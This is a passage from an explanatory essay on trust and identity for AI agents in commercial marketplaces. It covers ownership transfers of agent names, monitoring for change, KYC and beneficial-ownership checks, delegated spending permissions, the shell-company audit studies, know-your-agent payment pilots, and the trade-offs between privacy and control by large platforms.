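A registry could forbid transfers. This would stop open sales, but any remaining sales would happen in secret, with the seller handing over a private key. The buyer can't be sure that the seller has deleted every copy of the key, which should at least lower the price. But the ban would also hurt honest businesses. If the pump-seal supplier sold its whole operation, the new owner would get no credit for the 3,000 past deliveries, even if the same staff kept sending the same seals from the same warehouse. An owner about to retire would also have less reason to behave well in the final months, because they couldn't sell the name.

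A milder rule is to require public notice of a new owner or model. This costs little, and a buying agent can check for the notice every time. An honest seller would lose some privacy and perhaps some of the name's value, though in Deb's model customers keep trusting a name they have seen change hands. But someone who buys a name to abuse it won't announce the purchase, so hiding a change has to cost more than announcing it. For example, the marketplace could confiscate a stake when it discovers an undisclosed owner.

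A marketplace could also temporarily reduce an agent's standing after a sale. Suppose a name's record allows $10,000 of open orders, an honest owner earns a 5% fee on that amount each month, and a thief could steal half of it once. The marketplace cuts the limit to $2,500 for the first three months after the sale.

| New owner | Value of the name without the cut | Value with the cut | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
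| Honest, stays for 24 months | $12,000 | $10,875 | 9% |
| Thief, steals in the first month | $5,000 | $1,250 | 75% |

If the name costs $3,000, the cut makes an immediate theft unprofitable, while an honest owner still makes a good profit. A thief can wait for the limit to recover, but has to do three months of honest work first. The three-month length is a guess. It would have covered the case of QuickLens, whose new owner attacked after 16 days, but not The Great Suspender, whose new owner waited about four months.

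Cutting the limit in the same way would be a bad response to a new model. An agent that gets a new model every two months would never return to its full limit, and its deployer might put off security fixes to avoid the penalty. The main doubt after an update is about competence, rather than about motives as it is after a change of owner. A buyer could therefore keep trusting the deployer to deliver or refund, and reduce only the orders that depend on the model's skill, such as seals made from a drawing.

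Fresh inspection suits that second kind of doubt. A $700 test after a change of model could show whether the agent still reads drawings correctly, and the deployer would lose the fee and perhaps a few days of sales. Urgent fixes shouldn't have to wait for the result, so a marketplace could let the new version start at once with a lower limit. A test on the day the agent is sold would be much less useful, since a dishonest new owner can leave it unchanged until the inspector has gone. Unannounced checks over the next few months would be better.

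Monitoring for sudden shifts doesn't require anyone to report a change. *You've Changed* (Pantelaios, Nikiforakis and Kapravelos) analysed 922,684 versions of browser extensions collected over six years. It looked first for unusual ratings, then for the code that had turned a harmless extension malicious, and then for other extensions with similar changes. When attackers disguise their code, the timing of their updates may still expose them. *Time Is of the Essence* (Olsson, 2026) groups extensions with similar update patterns, which can link those in the same campaign even when they share no obvious code, web domains or developer details. A marketplace could do the same with supposedly independent agents, although honest customers of one hosting company might also receive updates at the same time.

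Ratings alone are a slow way to detect a change in an agent. If the supplier's agent used to fail once in 1,000 deals and now fails once in 20, it takes 59 deals to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A marketplace that suspended the agent at its first failure would catch the change fairly quickly, but it would also suspend an unchanged agent about once every 1,000 deals, which an honest supplier would resent. Ratings also can't warn buyers about a new owner who takes every open payment on the same afternoon, because there are no earlier failures to detect.

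Monitoring where an account is used can help detect rentals, since a freelancer who lives in Texas shouldn't be logging in from China. North Koreans who rent accounts pay Americans to keep the laptops in their homes, so that the logins appear to come from the United States.

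## Tying agents to verified people and companies

Identity binding links an agent to a verified owner, so complaints, bans and lawsuits can follow the owner even if the agent's name changes. This helps because a supplier can register a new name for its agent for less than a dollar, but the owner can't easily get a new passport.

An agent can be tied to its owner without making the owner's name public. Chan and colleagues suggest that an intermediary could hold the name and release it only to authorised parties, much as internet providers give customers' details to criminal investigators. An agent can also be tied to several parties, such as the employee who uses it, the manager who reviews its work, the company that employs them both, or an insurer that has accepted some of the responsibility. Since the agent isn't a legal person, a cheated customer can only make a claim against one of these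 parties. The link can also be evidence that an agent made a contract on a particular company's behalf.

### What a KYC check involves

Banks already do the first half of this process under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which legally require a bank to establish who a customer is before serving them. Suppose the pump-seal supplier applies to a marketplace that does the same.

The marketplace starts with documents. A strict firm in St Kitts that sets up companies for clients asked one applicant for copies of a passport or driving licence and of two utility bills, each certified by a notary or similar official as matching the original. It also required two reference letters, one of them from a bank, sent directly by the people who wrote them.

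If the applicant is a company, the marketplace also has to identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Under new EU rules, anyone with a stake of 25% or more counts, according to Baker McKenzie's *New UBO rules come into force* (2026). Someone who owns 60% of a holding company that owns half of the supplier has an indirect stake of 30%, so the marketplace needs her name too. Five friends with 20% each would fall below the threshold, which is why such rules also cover people who control a company by other means.

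Next, the marketplace compares the names of the company, its directors and its owners with government sanctions lists. Common names produce many false matches, so somebody has to compare birth dates and addresses. The marketplace keeps monitoring the account after it opens. If a supplier that usually receives $10,000 a month suddenly receives $400,000 from a country where it has never had customers, the marketplace should ask why, and a bank might have to report it.

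### From the customer to the agent

A KYC check identifies the customer but doesn't show which agents may act for them or what those agents may do. The customer has to specify both when delegating authority.

Suppose the manufacturer's finance director signs a permission that lets the purchasing agent spend up to $5,000 on pump seals until Friday. The permission includes the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the permission can't use it without the matching private key. When the agent places an order, the supplier checks the director's and the agent's signatures, the goods, the amount and the date, and asks whether the manufacturer has withdrawn the permission.

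The purchasing agent may hand part of the job to another agent. Otsuka and colleagues explain that each handover must narrow the permission. If the payment agent receives permission to pay only one invoice for $1,200, someone who hijacks it can't order anything else. The OAuth protocol handles a single handover well but not a chain of them. As of April 2026, no standard in use let the supplier check such a chain back to the finance director.

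Copying an agent can also defeat a spending limit. Thirty copies of the purchasing agent could each show the same $5,000 permission to a different supplier and spend $150,000 in total, and each supplier would see a valid order. Somebody who sees all the payments, such as the manufacturer's bank, has to keep a running total.

As with website certificates, withdrawing a permission helps only if suppliers check whether it has been withdrawn. Short-lived permissions also need constant renewal, and a person who has to approve each one can't keep up with thousands of agents. The manufacturer could let software renew permissions within limits set by the finance director, but then her approval means less each time. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of company systems that found 144 non-human identities, including ordinary scripts, for every human one. The employee named on a permission may therefore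 be responsible for far more software than they can monitor.

### Asking thousands of firms for an anonymous company

Someone who can't replace their passport can still buy another company. Shell companies have no real business of their own but can own property and hold bank accounts. They cost between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, and some are ready within hours. Most serve legal purposes. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, requires countries to make sure the authorities can find out who really owns a company. In many places this depends on the firms that set companies up for clients.

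Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether these firms do what the rules require. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, mostly in 2010 and 2011. In each email, they asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. Of the firms that replied, 48% asked for less than the researchers' standard, a certified copy of an official photo identity document, including 22% that asked for no identification at all.

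Refusals count as following the rules in those percentages. A later paper by some of the same researchers gives reply counts for 7,146 of the approaches. Of the roughly 2,000 replies that didn't refuse, 30% asked for no identification.

The researchers assigned different versions of the email at random. The table shows the results for the international sample, which included only a few American firms.

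| Version of the email | Emails | No reply | Refused | Offered a company without ID | Wanted uncertified ID | Wanted certified ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer from a low-risk country | 1,118 | 44.9% | 11.1% | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% |
| Signs of corruption | 429 | 53.6% | 8.4% | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% |
| Signs of terrorist financing | 425 | 58.1% | 10.1% | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% |
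| Mentioned the rules and penalties | 383 | 49.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 19.3% | 15.9% |
| Offered extra money for confidentiality | 381 | 49.9% | 12.3% | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% |

The firms were supposed to be more careful with riskier customers. They replied less often to the apparent terrorist financier, but among those that offered a company, 17% still asked for no identification, compared with 20% for the ordinary customer and 23% for the apparently corrupt official. Reminding firms of the rules and penalties didn't make them stricter.

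The researchers emphasise that firms were less likely to demand certified documents when offered extra money. But firms also became less likely to offer a company without any identification, doing so in response to 6.0% of emails rather than 8.7%, so the money doesn't seem to have made an anonymous company easier to get.

American firms were especially bad at asking for identification. In a separate sample of 1,722 American firms, 77% of emails got no reply, mostly because the firms never answer strangers, as a harmless follow-up email showed. Of the firms that did reply, 41.5% asked for no identification, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. Firms in tax havens were much stricter than those in rich countries. A customer would have had to approach more than 25 firms in a tax haven to get an anonymous company, but only about ten in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. *Anonymous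 shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) reports the same ranking and adds that firms in tax havens responded to mentions of international law.

The rules can work, since several countries that regulate these firms had near-perfect records, but tougher laws alone may achieve little. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes a second round of about 5,400 approaches in 2020 and 2021. Despite a decade of new laws, offers without identification rose from 8.7% to 10% of approaches, and demands for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different lists of firms, so compliance may not have fallen, but there was no sign that it had improved. Both rounds measured what firms said by email, and some might have asked for documents before completing a sale.

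Findley, Nielson and Sharman also tested banks. For *Banking bad?* (2024), they set up real shell companies of varying apparent risk and used them to ask all the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. Like the firms, the banks were remarkably insensitive to this risk. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) similarly reports that banks and other providers kept accepting customers who might pose a high risk of financial crime.

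The laxest checker a marketplace for agents accepts matters more than the strictest. If one inquiry in ten produces an anonymous company, and the answers are independent, someone who writes to 22 firms has a 90% chance of getting at least one. A marketplace that accepts companies from anywhere without asking who owns them can therefore expect a banned supplier to return within a few weeks, for perhaps $1,000. That is still over a thousand times the price of a new agent name, and enough to stop someone who cheats on a few $50 orders and then moves on.

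### Company-ownership registers in 2026

A government register of beneficial owners could save the marketplace some of this work if somebody checks the entries. Findley and colleagues reported in 2022 that the British register listed a Mr XXXXXX and a Mr Jesus Christ who lived in "Heaven". At the time, owners had to declare themselves but didn't have to provide any proof.

The United States has largely abandoned its register of company owners. In August 2026, the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced that American companies and citizens would be permanently exempt from reporting owners to FinCEN, its financial crime agency, and that FinCEN would delete what they had already reported. The rule took effect on 14 August, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*.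 Some foreign companies registered to do business in the U.S. must still report, but they can leave out their American owners. The law firm Butler Snow thinks the matter may not be settled (*FinCEN finalizes changes to the Corporate Transparency Act*). For now, a marketplace that wants to know who owns a Delaware company has to ask the company and check the answer itself.

The European Union is keeping its beneficial ownership registers but limiting who can read them. EU law has required the registers since 2015, according to Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026). Member states began closing them to the public in late 2022, after a court ruling. Under a newer directive, outsiders need a legitimate interest to read them, which the law presumes for journalists, campaign groups and academics who work on money laundering and related crimes.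 Member states have until July 2026 to put these access rules into national law, according to Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules*.

EU countries have made uneven progress on their beneficial ownership registers. In September 2025 the European Commission warned 11 countries that had missed an earlier deadline, according to Law360 (2025). When campaigners tested access in 14 countries that month, Ireland refused them, according to Transparency International Ireland's *TI tested access to beneficial ownership registers in 14 EU countries* (2025). Czechia closed its public register in December 2025 until it had new procedures in place, reports Kyckr, a company that sells ownership data. In mid-2026 it was still unclear when Italy's register would be fully working, according to A&O Shearman's *Operation of the register of beneficial owners*.

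These registers are of little use to an ordinary buyer. According to Mondaq's *Beneficial ownership register*, Italy gives access to the authorities, businesses that must check their customers by law, and anyone who can show a legitimate interest. A bank can look up the supplier's owners as part of a KYC check, but the manufacturer would have to show a legitimate interest. By Kyckr's timetable, registers have had to answer such requests within 12 working days since 10 November 2026, a limit too long to help a buyer who needs pump seals within a few days. Buyers will mostly have to rely on a bank or marketplace that has already done the check.

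### Stopping fraud and tracing it

KYC checks prevent some misconduct. A marketplace that records each owner's passport can refuse owners it has banned, unless they persuade somebody else to apply. The checks also turn away people unwilling to show documents. Chan and colleagues mention a man who used AI to generate music, played it through many fake accounts, and defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars. If each account had needed a different verified person, he would have had to recruit those people or steal their identities. But some people rent out their verified accounts, and a verified supplier may still sell faulty seals.

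Documents on file are often more useful after the harm than before it. If the supplier takes $100,000 and disappears, the police can order the marketplace to hand over the passport copy. If nobody collected a copy, no order can produce it. *Global Shell Games* quotes one firm as saying that "no information is taken, so none can be given". The police also need help from foreign authorities if the file or the owner is abroad, and they are unlikely to seek it over a $50 order. So the prospect of being traced probably deters large thefts much more than small ones.

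Whether the benefits of KYC rules justify their cost is disputed. Critics compare what banks spend on the checks with the criminal money that governments recover. That comparison leaves out deterrence, which could be the main benefit, though nobody can count the crimes it prevents. Findley and colleagues argue that the amount of money seized is a poor measure of how many violations go unnoticed. Even some of the system's leaders have been scathing about the results. David Lewis, then the FATF's executive secretary, said in 2019 that the measures expected of banks had a "100% failure rate" because people treated them as boxes to tick.

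Suppose a marketplace pays $20 to check a supplier's owners, and one supplier in 1,000 would steal $10,000. The average loss is $10 per supplier, so even a perfect check would cost more than it saved. If the thief would take $100,000 instead, the average loss is $100, and the check saves money if it stops more than one thief in five. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a marketplace might check owners when a supplier asks for a higher order limit rather than when it first joins.

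### The know-your-agent pilots

Payment companies are now extending these checks to agents under the label "know your agent" (KYA). One reason is that their fraud filters can mistake an agent's normal behavior for an attack. Lev Brodsky of the payments company FinteqHub gives the example of a purchase made at 3 a.m. from a cloud server, in *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026).

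On 20 October 2026, Visa announced a live pilot with two companies that handle business invoices, BILL for buyers and Billtrust for suppliers. Radar Digital's *Visa, BILL and Billtrust test payments with AI agents* (2026) describes the steps. The buyer approves an invoice and the payment instructions. A BILL agent registered in a directory run by Visa then starts the payment with a tokenised credential, a substitute for the real card details. Billtrust authenticates the agent using Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and lets it into the supplier's payment portal without a password or a test to check that the visitor is human. The supplier's rules about which payments it accepts still apply.

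Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026) describes these as payments without human authentication, which is true of the last step. But a person has already decided whom to pay and how much, so the agent has little room to do harm. The companies say real payments are going through but haven't disclosed how many, for what amounts, or when the service will be more widely available.

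The other pilot gives the agent slightly more freedom. Kinexys, the blockchain unit of J.P. Morgan's payments business, worked with Hyundai Card, a South Korean credit card company. Hyundai Card's agent looks after the company's euros in a Frankfurt account and can request currency trades to keep enough money there. Kinexys's own agent verifies the identity and authority of Hyundai Card's agent and checks each request against a mandate Hyundai Card has signed. It then makes the trade, passes the request to a person or refuses it. Only the first phase is complete, and it involved one agent on each side.

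In both pilots the companies already knew each other and had agreed in advance what the agent could do. Daly concludes that such systems are far from letting agents choose suppliers, negotiate and pay on their own. Visa (2026) reports a July test that went a little further, in which an agent from the Chinese payments company Lianlian found a product sample and bought it from a supplier in one continuous process. The test was small, covering only one sample, and the companies that ran it announced the result themselves.

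Visa's *AI agents and security* envisages pilots that would need confirmation that an agent is acting for a legitimate, verified business, which is harder to establish than the agent's identity. A directory entry could provide that confirmation if someone has done a proper know-your-customer (KYC) check on the business. Otherwise, the entry shows only that the agent is the registered one, which buyers could already learn from a signature.

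### Permission plus limits

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, advises public services and established businesses to make three checks on every request that matters. The service checks that a known operator signed the request, that the customer's permission is still valid and covers this exact action, and that the action stays within the service's own limits, such as a spending cap, a list of allowed actions, or a requirement for fresh confirmation from the customer before anything unusual or irreversible. The customer then gets a receipt and can challenge or undo the result.

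The limits matter most, because many agents will carry no evidence at all. An agent working inside a customer's browser uses the customer's login and looks like the customer. A service that can't tell them apart has to apply the same limits to both, which will annoy some customers. Loosemore suggests treating a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, but not as proof that a human clicked the button.

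Loosemore also gives an example of a problem that identity checks can't solve. Objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service that files them. If a real homeowner wanted each objection filed, they would all pass every identity check, but the municipality would still have five times as many to read. The briefing explicitly leaves open whether an approach that suits payments will work for benefits, housing or health.

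### What the law requires

An agent that spends money is usually already tied to a verified person, because the money comes from a bank account or card whose issuer had to verify the customer's identity. Chan and colleagues note that an agent's actions on such services can be attributed to the user by default. Some payment laws also require the customer to take part. Visa and the Spanish bank BBVA used a fingerprint-style login in a test purchase by an agent to satisfy an EU rule on authenticating customers, according to PYMNTS's *Visa and BBVA Show AI Agents Can Pay on Card Rails*.

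Rules written for AI do less to identify who is responsible. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed five jurisdictions in April 2026:

| Jurisdiction | Rules and guidance relevant to agent identity |
|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act transparency duties, due to apply from August 2026; digital identity wallets designed for citizens |
| United States | A NIST concept paper and a standards initiative, but no federal law on AI identity |
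| China | Mandatory labels on AI-generated content; draft rules against using virtual humans to get round identity checks |
| Japan | A law promoting AI, with no binding obligations |
| Singapore | A governance framework for AI agents, and security guidance that covers identity spoofing |

The EU's transparency duties include telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, but this doesn't tell them who runs it. Otsuka and colleagues also found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. The EU's AI Act, for example, doesn't assign responsibility when an agent goes beyond what its principal allowed. Ordinary contract law still applies, but even if the manufacturer knows who the supplier's owner is, it might have to argue in court over whether that owner must pay for something the agent did against instructions.

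A sensible law could start with companies whose agents sell to the public or handle other people's money. Such a company already has a registered name and address, so it loses little privacy by attaching them to its agents. A person who uses an agent to compare medical treatments would lose much more privacy if the agent carried their name.

### Privacy, exclusion and control by large platforms

The surveillance risk that Flanagan sees in agent identifiers grows if the identifiers can be traced to a verified person. An agent's instructions can reveal more than a browsing history does, including what the person is trying to achieve and the most they can spend.

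Chan and colleagues, who favour identity binding, accept much of this. They warn that losing anonymity could expose people to harassment and discourage them from whistleblowing or expressing new ideas. Identity records could also be stolen, even from a service that meant to share them only with authorised parties. They conclude that binding isn't appropriate for every use of agents.

Chan and colleagues' main reply is to keep the name confidential until somebody has a good reason to see it. The marketplace, or a separate intermediary, would know who owns the supplier's agent, while buyers would see only that a verified owner exists. This protects people against curious buyers but not against a hacked intermediary or a government that defines "a good reason" however it likes. They leave open who may request the information and under what conditions. An intermediary could reduce the damage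 from a leak by deleting the passport copy and keeping only what it needs to recognise the owner again, but then it would have less to give investigators.

Chan and colleagues also mention the option of revealing one fact and hiding the rest. The manufacturer only needs to know that the supplier is a registered company, that somebody has checked its owners, and that it can pay a refund. The supplier's agent would also need a different pseudonym in each marketplace to keep services from linking its activities. But then a supplier banned from one marketplace could join another with a clean record, unless the intermediary passed on the ban.

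Like personhood credentials, KYC checks shut out honest people who lack the right documents. A service can avoid much of this by asking for identification only when the stakes are high. It might let any agent read its catalogue, but require a signed permission for a $50 order and a verified company for a $5,000 one. Loosemore's spending caps and confirmations would cover the smaller orders.

Control by large platforms is harder to avoid. Chan and colleagues expect digital platforms to be crucial to spreading identity binding, and suggest that it could grow out of existing logins such as Google accounts, which already work on many other sites. That would be convenient, but a small developer who lost a Google account or a place in Visa's directory could lose most of their customers at once. Otsuka and colleagues find that current products use incompatible credentials, which gives buyers a reason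 to pick the largest system. Requiring directories to accept KYC checks from any qualified issuer and to hear appeals would help, but it would also let in the lax issuers that made anonymous companies so easy to buy.

Some agents will stay outside any such system. Anyone can run an open model on their own computer, give it their own passwords and tell nobody. Loosemore advises organisations to prepare for a future in which agents identify themselves only if they volunteer to or have to. A pump-seal supplier that receives an order through an ordinary customer account may never learn that an agent placed it. The supplier can still hold the account owner to the order, ask for confirmation if the amount is unusual, and wait for the payment to clear before shipping.
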